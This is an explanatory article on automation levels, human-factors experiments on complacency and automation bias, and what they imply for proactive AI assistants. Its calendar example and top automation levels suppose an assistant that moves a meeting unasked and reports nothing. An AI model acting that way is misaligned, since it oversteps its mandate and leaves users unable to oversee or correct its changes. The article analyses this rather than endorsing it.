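# How much initiative should an AI assistant take? Evidence from automation in plants, railways and ships

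## What automation levels are, and what taking initiative means

Automation means handing work from people to machines, but rarely all of it. In an oil refinery, an automatic controller holds the temperatures steady while an operator watches the screens. On a railway, software may set the routes for most trains while a signaller deals with the late ones. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have examined how well people in such arrangements keep watch, how much they still know about the process, and how they cope when the machine stops or goes wrong. Designers now use the vocabulary of that research for AI assistants, programs that can read a person's mail and calendar and act on what they find. Some of these assistants start work that nobody requested. The older vocabulary doesn't describe this well, because the engineers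 who coined it had in mind machines that a person starts.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles and their mechanical arms by remote control. A robot that could do the whole job alone was beyond the technology of the day, so they set out intermediate arrangements, in which a computer takes over part of a decision and a person keeps the rest. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reprint the original wording. In substance, with an overheating pump in a chemical plant as the example, the levels run like this:

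| Level | Who does what | The overheating pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and hands over only the execution | The operator decides to change pumps and presses the button |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | A screen lists three: slow the pump, open a bypass, start the spare |
| 3 | The computer also recommends one option, which the person may ignore | The same list, with the spare pump marked as best |
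| 4 | The computer selects one action; the person decides whether to do it | The screen shows only "start the spare pump" |
| 5 | The computer carries out its choice if the person approves | The spare starts when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer announces its choice in time for the person to stop it | The spare starts in two minutes unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then reports | The spare starts and a message follows |
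| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The spare starts; the operator learns of it by querying the system |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report | The spare starts; the software settles what reaches the screen |
| 10 | The computer decides whether the job needs doing, does it, and decides whether to report | The software judges that the pump needs relief, changes over, and may show nothing |

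The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most for anyone who leaves the control room. If the operator is absent, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upward, a person can only repair what the computer has already done.

Many later writers use a shorter wording from 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1, the computer now gives no help at all, and at level 10 it "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Level 10 no longer includes the condition that the computer first decides whether the job needs doing, which is the only part of the original scale that touches on initiative. Some versions keep this condition. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), the top-level computer acts "if it feels it should".

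Other researchers have used fewer levels. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 scale, which Gawron also describes, has five: no automation, advice, action with the person's consent, action subject to the person's veto, and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they are better able to step in when they have to.

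### Stages, and the degree of automation

A level measures how much of the work the machine takes over, but not which part. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the pump example, a sensor reads the temperature of a bearing, software concludes that the bearing is failing, a person or a machine chooses the spare pump, and a motor starts.

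Each stage can have its own level of automation. A plant may automate the diagnosis completely and leave the response to the operator. In other cases, an operator works out by eye that something is wrong, then presses one button to start an automatic shutdown sequence.

Researchers combine level and stage into a single ranking, the *degree of automation*. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it has a higher level of automation within a stage or if its automation reaches a later stage. Software that diagnoses a fault and recommends a remedy thus ranks above software that only diagnoses. The ranking does not measure how far apart systems are, so nobody can say that one is twice as automated as another, and some pairs cannot be ranked at all. For example, one program might perform the entire diagnosis and stop there, while another gives a few hints about the diagnosis and then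 a hint about what to do. The first has the higher level, but the second reaches the later stage. The concept is still useful for stating the routine-failure trade-off, the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves normal performance and worsens performance when the automation fails.

### What remains for the person

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such a trade-off might exist, mainly with process plants in mind. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy work can make the hard work harder, because people keep up the necessary skill and knowledge by using them.

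An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new setting by hand makes few adjustments, and the output gets there smoothly. An inexperienced operator sends it swinging back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have lost some of that skill, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which a person who has been watching rather than doing is worse at detecting trouble or at taking over. The studies that Bainbridge cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. She inferred that watching could turn the former into the latter, because physical skills fade without use. A takeover is usually needed when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than average when the operator has less.

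Automation also reduces operators' *situation awareness*, which is their knowledge of a system's current state, what it means and what will probably happen next. Operators who ran plants by hand might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automatic control doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

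Bainbridge noted from studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A classic way to make operators pay attention to a steady process is to have them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy down figures without taking them in. *Complacency*, a different failing, is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Glancing only now and then at a system that almost never fails may be sensible.

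Plants fit alarms because people are bad at watching for rare events, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. An operator shows it when they miss a fault because they took a quiet alarm panel as proof that the plant was healthy. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer control the trend. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

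*Mode confusion* is the belief that a system is in one operating state when it is in another. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. A manager at home who assumed the automatic controls were running would have been experiencing mode confusion. Missing feedback makes such mistakes easier to make. Gawron cites an analysis of 136 oil refining incidents in which control design was one of the main categories, and lack of feedback was the main cause within that category.

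Bainbridge still did not recommend less automation across the board. Some failures, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within seconds, and only an automatic response is quick enough. For slower processes, she suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. She argued that the most successful automated plants might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely face problems.

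*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on scattered studies and familiarity with industrial plants. It contains no new experiment comparing more automation with less, so its main claim was a prediction for others to test. One study that Bainbridge cited is closely relevant to software that offers advice. In that study, the system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

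### Initiative and autonomy

*Initiative* means starting something the user did not ask for, from a notice to a completed action. *Autonomy* is how far a system carries a task without approval, whoever started it. The two vary separately. A gas alarm has initiative but almost no autonomy, because it sounds without a request and then leaves the response to people. A batch controller that runs a chemical recipe for nine hours after an operator presses "start" has considerable autonomy but no initiative.

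Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale deals with autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who object to level scales on several grounds, went back to the original table in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) and found details that the popular short version omits. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". For each level, Sheridan and Verplank listed what the person does and what the computer does, with arrows between the two. Only the person could request options, and only the computer could report. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the scale assumes a human supervisor who initiates the activity and then has to monitor it.

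They also separate two meanings of autonomy that people often confuse in everyday speech. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to do a task without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine at level 6 may be able to do every part of a task but have no self-directedness, because a person gave it the task. Self-directedness is close to initiative, but a system can be free to choose its methods and still never start anything. Later writers often miss the distinction. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, for example, misreads nine of the ten levels by describing all ten as steps at which an agent gets increasing initiative.

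Suppose an office worker has a budget review and a call with a supplier, both at ten o'clock on Thursday. An assistant with access to the calendar notices the clash, and nobody has asked it to look. It could respond in at least six ways:

| Step | What the assistant does | Nearest level | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stays silent | Detects the clash and does nothing | Level 1, in the 2000 wording | An assistant that found the clash and one that never looked get the same level |
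| 2. Notifies | Points out the two meetings | None | The scale begins with options for action, and a notice contains none |
| 3. Suggests a fix | Proposes moving the supplier call to two o'clock | 3 or 4 | The worker had not asked for advice |
| 4. Prepares the fix and asks | Finds a free hour, drafts the message to the supplier and waits for approval | 5 | Much of the work is complete before the worker hears of the problem |
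| 5. Acts and reports, with an undo option | Moves the call, tells the worker and offers to reverse the change | 7 | The scale has a veto before the action but no reversal after it |
| 6. Acts without reporting | Moves the call and sends the worker nothing | 8, 9 or 10 | The level depends on whether the worker can find out by asking, and on who decided that the job needed doing |

Every step from the notice onward counts as initiative because the worker requested none of it. With each step, the assistant does more before a person has a say. The old scale captures little of this. If the worker had typed "sort out my Thursday clash" and the assistant had moved the call and reported back, that would also be level 7, and the calendar would end up the same. But that worker would know a change was coming and would presumably have thought about which meeting matters more, while a worker who gave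 no order may learn of the clash and its solution in the same message.

The ten levels have no place for a notice that points out a clash, but the four stages help describe it. The assistant gathers and analyses the information without help, so those two stages are highly automated, while the choice of a remedy stays entirely manual. If the assistant does the same gathering and analysis but withholds the result, its silence may be tactful, since the worker may have double-booked on purpose, or it may be a failure. Neither the levels nor the stages distinguish these two cases.

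The undo option resembles level 6, where the computer announces an action in time for the person to stop it. In the calendar case, a level 6 assistant would announce that it will move the call at noon unless the worker objects, which falls between asking first and reporting afterwards. Undo, however, comes after the assistant has acted, when the supplier has already received the new time and may have rearranged an afternoon around it. Undo restores the calendar, but the worker still has to apologize to the supplier.

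An *approval prompt* is an AI agent's request for permission before it takes an action, as in the fourth step. Designers of "mixed-initiative" software, in which either the person or the program can start an action, have mostly stayed near or below this level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined such tools for exploring data and found only five of the ten levels in use. One tool proposed merging or splitting groups of documents and gave the user some time to accept or decline. At the highest level in the review, the tool acted and then informed the person.

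### Five roles for the user

A newer scale is based on the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They illustrate the scale's five levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and runs the research while the agent helps on demand, for instance by summarising a report or completing a line of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work and asks the user about preferences; the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take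 over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues use the format of a final report to distinguish the user's role as a consultant from the role of an approver. The agent asks a consultant what they want from the report, whereas it asks an approver to accept its decision to write a casual document in bullet points. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem of the approver's role, since a user who is no longer closely involved in the work may approve things without much care.

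Their central claim is that developers choose an agent's autonomy and need not let it rise with the agent's ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. In the test they propose, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets more human help each round until it passes. The kind of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This partly mixes autonomy with ability, because an agent might need help either because its developers made it wait for approval or because it is not very good at the tasks.

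Initiative mostly falls outside this scale too. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so all five levels begin with a request. Even so, the agent with the least autonomy can show more initiative than the agent with the most. The operator-level agent, which has the least, follows what the user is doing on the screen and may suggest search queries unasked, provided it waits for approval before acting on a suggestion. The observer-level agent, which has the most, writes the whole report by itself, but only after someone asks for one.

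The double-booked meeting shows another problem with the five roles. If an assistant prepares a fix and asks for approval, its user could be an operator or an approver, and a single approval prompt isn't enough to tell which. If the assistant moves the call and offers to undo the move, its user reviews finished work and can reverse it, which none of the five roles quite describes. Even so, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for sorting a company's own agents by risk, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside several rival scales.

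Consumer agents of late 2026 can already take the kind of initiative in the calendar example. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants, called Dots, that spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts, or notice that a television the user bought has become cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can also hold a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill. It is less clear whether a warning from a standing assignment counts as initiative, because the user asked for the watching in general but not for the particular warning that arrives weeks later.

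## Laboratory experiments with simulated plants

Researchers can test whether more automation leaves people less able to cope when it fails by running the same plant with different degrees of automation and then making the automation fail on purpose. No refinery would allow this, so they simulate a simplified plant on a computer and recruit volunteers, usually students, to run it. After some training, each volunteer works with an aid that diagnoses faults, recommends repairs or carries them out. The aid is always right at first, but later it gives a wrong diagnosis, misses a fault or stops working. The computer logs every mouse click and how long the plant spends outside its limits.

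In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign each volunteer an aid. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the aid is the cause. Cause is harder to establish from accident reports, because plants with more automation also differ from others in age, staffing and many other respects.

### Choosing routes and clearing boxes

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris set the pattern for these experiments with a navigation task rather than a simulated plant. They gave volunteers an expert system, a program that offers a specialist's advice. After it failed, people took longer to reach decisions, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive thinking, since someone who looks over an answer takes in less of the problem than someone who has to work it out. In *Human Performance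 Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that performance suffered most in the group whose system acted with the person's consent. Giving final approval had evidently not kept the group's members involved, which matters for software with approval prompts.

Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a more elaborate test in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The full report appeared two years later as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. They received rewards for clearing boxes and penalties for missing them. There were always too many boxes to clear, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers split the work into four functions: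 monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. They created ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed all the work back to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening on it.

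In normal running, students cleared the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out their choices but people still did all the planning. Students did worse when person and computer generated strategies together than when either did so alone, so software that adds its suggestions to a person's own ideas may harm performance. But students who worked entirely by hand missed the most boxes.

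When the automation failed, students took longest to regain control at levels 3 and 8, and cleared fewer boxes once they had it. At both levels, they could queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley attribute the poor recovery to students planning the next few boxes and no longer attending to the current ones. Level 3 is close to manual work on the scale, so recovery did not steadily worsen as automation increased, and even a low level could impair it by letting people stop attending to the current task.

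The answers about situation awareness were also unexpected. Students understood the state of the task better at levels where they did not have to select the strategy alone, including full automation, presumably because they had less to do. However, these rankings of individual levels are based on little data: thirty students had two failure trials each, which makes sixty trials, or about six per level.

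At Idaho National Laboratory, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) found something much closer to a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures, reported in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*. They built a mock chemical works whose two product streams imitate a small nuclear plant that supplies both electricity and heat. With more automation, people kept the works within limits better in normal conditions, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when something failed, sometimes catastrophically. With manual control, routine performance was worse but steadier. When the software proposed actions and the person chose among them, fault handling was preserved but routine performance was somewhat worse. Letting users change the level of automation did not remove the trade-off.

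### A life-support system with a wrong diagnosis

At the Technical University of Berlin, Dietrich Manzey's group has run a series of experiments with one simulated plant, the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a valve leaks, sticks or blocks, or a sensor fails. A master alarm then lights up and a clock starts. The volunteer has to find the cause, order the right repair from a menu and keep the damaged subsystem in range by hand during the sixty-second repair. Meanwhile, the volunteer has two side jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

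Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for a day and then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other groups each had one of three aids, all of which displayed the same diagnosis when the alarm came on. The session had five forty-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and fifth blocks, and the aids were available in the three between. The fourth block ended with an extra fault, for which the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis.

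| Aid | What the volunteer still had to do | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time with oxygen out of range | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Plan and carry out every action | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Carry out the listed actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, advice and repair | Confirm the diagnosis and plan | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

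While the aids worked, their users diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the manual group. The repair aid gave the best control of the oxygen level, as expected, because it was the only aid that did any controlling. It was the most automated of the three, but it did nothing until the volunteer confirmed, much like an AI agent with an approval prompt. Surprisingly, its users, who needed only one click to finish the job, accepted the diagnosis almost eight seconds sooner than the other two aided groups, even though all three saw the same diagnosis.

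Of the 42 volunteers with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 people with the same training identified the fault correctly, so this is a clear case of automation bias. The number of these errors hardly differed among the three aids, although Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with more automation. With only 14 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference, but the figures show no trend in the predicted direction.

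The results from the last block, when the volunteers returned to manual work, gave the trade-off some support. People who had used either of the less automated aids kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, thanks to practice. People who had used the repair aid did slightly worse than before. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, after the researchers had combined the two less automated groups. No group got worse at diagnosing faults. The people who had used the repair aid apparently got worse only at moving the controls, which the aid had done for them.

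An earlier experiment with essentially the same plant suggests the opposite. As Manzey and colleagues recount, Lorenz and others in 2002 compared an aid that gave a diagnosis and advice with one that also made the repair unless the operator vetoed it. People with the veto aid coped better when all automation failed, and they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. This may be because of a built-in delay rather than the veto. The aid always waited for a fixed interval before acting, and users could not shorten the wait by agreeing quickly, so they had time to check.

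An aid can also feel more helpful than it is. In another experiment with the simulation, volunteers with an aid managed faults faster, consulted fewer readings and rated their workload lower. But their heart measurements and performance on secondary tasks showed no matching drop in workload. People with a highly automated aid consulted as much information as people with a moderately automated one, so they did not seem to be less attentive.

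### Counting what people check

Someone who accepts every diagnosis unread looks perfect for as long as the aid is right. Results alone therefore cannot reveal complacency, and the Berlin researchers measured the checking itself. The plant hides its readings until a volunteer clicks on them and then shows each one for ten seconds, so the log contains everything that the person opened. For every fault, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a full check requires. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, define a score from this:

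*verification score = required readings opened before the repair order ÷ all required readings*

A score of 1 means a full check and 0 means no check. If a full check of a suspected leak takes four readings and the volunteer opens three, the score is 0.75.

This standard is strict, since an aid that has been right eighteen times in a row might not need a full check every time, especially when other tasks are waiting. But in these experiments the trainers had explicitly told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so a low score meant at least that a participant had not followed instructions.

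How low the scores are depends on which readings count as required. Manzey and colleagues counted both the readings that could help and the few that were decisive. Over the session, volunteers opened fewer of the merely helpful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the decisive ones. They seem to have learned to skip readings they didn't need. The real gaps in checking appeared with the most complicated faults, where a proper check also required operating a control and watching what happened. Users of the repair aid, who never had to operate the controls after sending a repair order, tended to skip this step.

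The log also can't show whether people took in the readings they opened. Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had moved through the readings at their usual pace, while the volunteers who caught the error slowed down when the numbers did not fit. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without registering what they meant.

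They tested this with 88 new volunteers, all of whom used the repair aid. As soon as a volunteer accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not completed the check. Four had completed it but could not report the readings correctly, and three of these remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower one. Only one person had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

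Bainbridge had observed that operators could copy figures into a log without taking them in, and these volunteers similarly clicked on information without absorbing it. The verification score is therefore an upper limit on how carefully people check. An office system that records whether someone opened a document before approving it could overstate their care in the same way.

### Training people with failures

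If people check an aid too little because they have never seen it fail, trainers could make it fail during training. The Berlin group first tried this with 24 volunteers. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the test afterwards, the first group checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although not perfectly. But when there was no alarm, they looked at the plant no more often than the others did.

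Bahner and colleagues therefore tested the opposite kind of failure. They analysed results from 23 volunteers in two groups. One group encountered ten faults during training, and the aid failed to report two of them. The experimenter made sure that members of this group knew they had missed something. The other group trained with an aid that made no errors and received only a warning. In the 100-minute test, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly, failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

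At the first silent failure, 80% of the people who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The trained group also checked the plant more often during quiet periods, making about 19 requests for information a minute against 14. Experiencing one real failure nearly removed the difference by the second silent failure, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group missed.

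None of this carried over to diagnoses. In both groups, people opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check the aid's advice, and 74% of all volunteers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the required readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. The volunteers evidently judged the aid separately as an alarm and as an adviser. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to see each main function fail.

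The silent failures are the part of this work most relevant to initiative. If people take silence as good news, those whose assistant usually mentions clashing meetings will find an unmentioned clash harder to spot than they would with no assistant. Every group in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had an alarm, so it does not test that comparison.

In the 88-person experiment, volunteers who saw the aid fail early were still more careful later that afternoon. Half of the volunteers received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, when the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, 2 of these 44 accepted its advice, compared with 9 of the other 44. Whether five or twenty correct diagnoses had come in between made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, volunteers who had seen an early failure kept checking 97% of the decisive readings for two hours, while the others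 checked 92%.

Participants' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid proved right again, but their checking stayed near its maximum. Questionnaires about trust may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully people check an assistant.

Even so, failure training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It also found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, which training does not change.

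### Trust, self-confidence and taking over

The life-support volunteers could choose whether to check an aid, but the experimenters decided when it was available. In John Lee and Neville Moray's simulated pasteurising plant, which had three automatic controllers, operators could switch between automatic and manual control as they liked. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators regularly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill as faults appeared and disappeared.

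Trust did not jump up and down with each fault. A fault's effects on it were spread over several trials. Nor did trust alone explain what operators did. An operator who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if they think they would do worse by hand, and one who trusts it may switch it off if they are sure of doing better. Lee and Moray's model of the choice has roughly this form:

*use of automation now = a × use last time + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance*

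The first term represents habit, the tendency of people to carry on as they were. The second represents their shift towards automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and away from it when their self-confidence is greater. The bias is each person's constant leaning, which in Lee's third experiment matched their general attitude to automation. For the three controllers, the model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use.

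Those are high figures for a model of human behaviour, though they reflect habit and personal bias as well as trust. The experimenters controlled the faults but only measured trust and self-confidence, so the evidence for causation is weaker than in a comparison of randomly assigned aids. For example, an operator who has just switched to manual might rate the controller lower to be consistent with that choice. But the model suggests how the out-of-the-loop problem could sustain itself. If long reliance on automation erodes people's confidence in their own skill, they become less inclined to take over, and so get less practice.

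In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust, which fits the Berlin findings on checking after a failure. In results from the pasteuriser that Muir and Moray reported in 1996, distrust of one function spread to others, whereas the Berlin volunteers kept their opinions of the alarm and the diagnosis separate. Muir and Moray also found that trust began as faith and only later was based on whether the machine was dependable and predictable. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. How trust develops is therefore less certain than the finding that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

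### Students and operators

Volunteers with a day's training lack a plant operator's experience. Le Blanc and colleagues suspected that in an earlier version of their experiment, with 101 psychology students, the volunteers were too new to the task to develop much situation awareness under any arrangement. Inexperience does not explain everything, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Experiments with students cannot show how much skill an expert loses. Bainbridge's prediction concerned operators with years of practice, whereas the life-support volunteers had a few hours, and the users of the repair aid mainly failed to improve rather than losing skills they already had.

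The limitation Manzey and colleagues stress most is the short duration of the experiments. In real plants, skills fade and checking habits settle over months and years, but the experiments last only hours. They think the weak effect they found on manual control may underestimate the real one. The short duration also affects how often failures occur. One wrong diagnosis after eighteen correct ones is rare by laboratory standards, but that rate would be alarmingly high in many control rooms.

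The capsule was simulated, so mistakes put nobody in danger, and the volunteers received €70 for completing the study. Real operators might check more because the danger is real, or less because they have production targets and colleagues waiting. The experiments can't show which matters more, so their percentages are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size in real workplaces.

### How reliable an aid has to be

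In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an alarm or diagnostic aid must be to do more good than harm. They took 35 data points from 20 studies comparing people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none, and fitted a straight line to the gain or loss in performance at each level of reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

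The estimate has a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side, so the turning point could plausibly lie anywhere from 56% to 84%. It is also an average over very different tasks. Reliability had a stronger effect when people were busy, probably because they relied on a poor aid to save effort for their other work. A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of mistake the aid makes. If one shift in a hundred has a fault, an alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time but useless. The figure also doesn't cover software that acts, where a mistake may already have changed something before anyone can disregard it.

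Even for diagnosis, the turning point depends on what people do with a wrong answer. Suppose that an aid is right with probability *r* and that people always succeed when it is right. When it is wrong, they reject it with probability *v* and then do as well as people without an aid, who succeed with probability *m*. Their overall success rate is *r* + (1 − *r*)*vm*, and the aid breaks even when

*r = m(1 − v) ÷ (1 − vm)*

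In the first life-support experiment, people without an aid succeeded about 91% of the time, and 57% of those with an aid rejected its first wrong diagnosis. At those rates, the aid has to be right about 81% of the time for people to do better with it than without it. In the second experiment, 95% of the volunteers who had already seen the aid fail rejected the wrong diagnosis, which lowers the threshold to about 31%. These thresholds are based only on correct repairs and leave out the time people spend checking. With an aid that is wrong two times in three, people would probably be quicker alone.

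## The pooled experiments and the challenge from nuclear control rooms

The experiments with simulated plants are small, and their results do not all agree. For example, the two life-support experiments that tested a return to manual work had opposite results. In experiments this small, luck could account for part of either result. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether there is an overall pattern.

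In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that supports the hypothesis of a routine-failure trade-off, which they also called the *lumberjack effect* because taller trees fall harder. The most direct challenge has come from two researchers who looked for the effect among licensed nuclear operators and did not find it.

### Pooling eighteen experiments

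Onnasch's team looked for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, and found eighteen. Four of their measures are relevant here. *Routine performance* is how well the person and the machine did together while the automation worked. *Return to manual* is how well people did the job by hand after the automation had failed completely. The other two are situation awareness and the workload people reported.

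A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between people. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and again by how well people performed. They counted two conditions as tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

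For each experiment, the team then calculated Kendall's tau, which expresses how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, A, B and C, in order of increasing automation. After a breakdown, the users of A and B do about equally well, and the users of C do significantly worse. That gives three pairs to compare. A and B tie on performance, so their pair counts neither way. In the pairs A–C and B–C, the more automated aid goes with worse performance, so both pairs disagree with the order of automation. The formula is

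*tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)*

which here gives (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82. If B's users had also done significantly worse than A's, all three pairs would disagree and tau would be −1.

The team averaged these figures across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | How the experiments divide |
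|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 3 zero or nearly so, 1 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The loss when people return to manual control is statistically significant, the loss of situation awareness is barely significant, and the drop in workload is not significant. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they looked only for differences in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

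The figure for situation awareness combines several measures. In some experiments, researchers froze the screen and asked people what was going on, and in others they used questionnaires. The team also counted errors as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice or missing a fault that the automation had not reported. The volunteers in Berlin who accepted a wrong diagnosis therefore count here and not under return to manual, which covers only automation that has stopped altogether. The weaker figure, −0.29, is more relevant to an AI assistant that keeps running but gets something wrong.

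### A boundary at choosing actions

Six of the experiments compared an aid that only helped people to understand a situation with one that also chose actions or carried them out. In these six alone, the trade-off was much stronger. The average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance went from −0.34 to −0.90. Onnasch's team concluded that the critical boundary lies between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. They reason that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so an operator who chooses each action understands the process better than one who is given a decision. They advise that people keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out if their ability to take over matters.

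This would be a convenient rule for AI assistants. In the calendar example, "these two meetings clash" is a notice and "move the supplier call to two o'clock" is a suggestion, so an assistant could give notices freely and suggestions sparingly.

But only two of the six experiments measured return to manual, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. Their figures are −0.82 and −1.00, and the −0.90 is the average of the two. Much of the overall result also depends on them. The other seven experiments that measured return to manual average about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few experiments. The +0.68 for routine performance is based on all six experiments, although their individual figures average nearer to +0.74.

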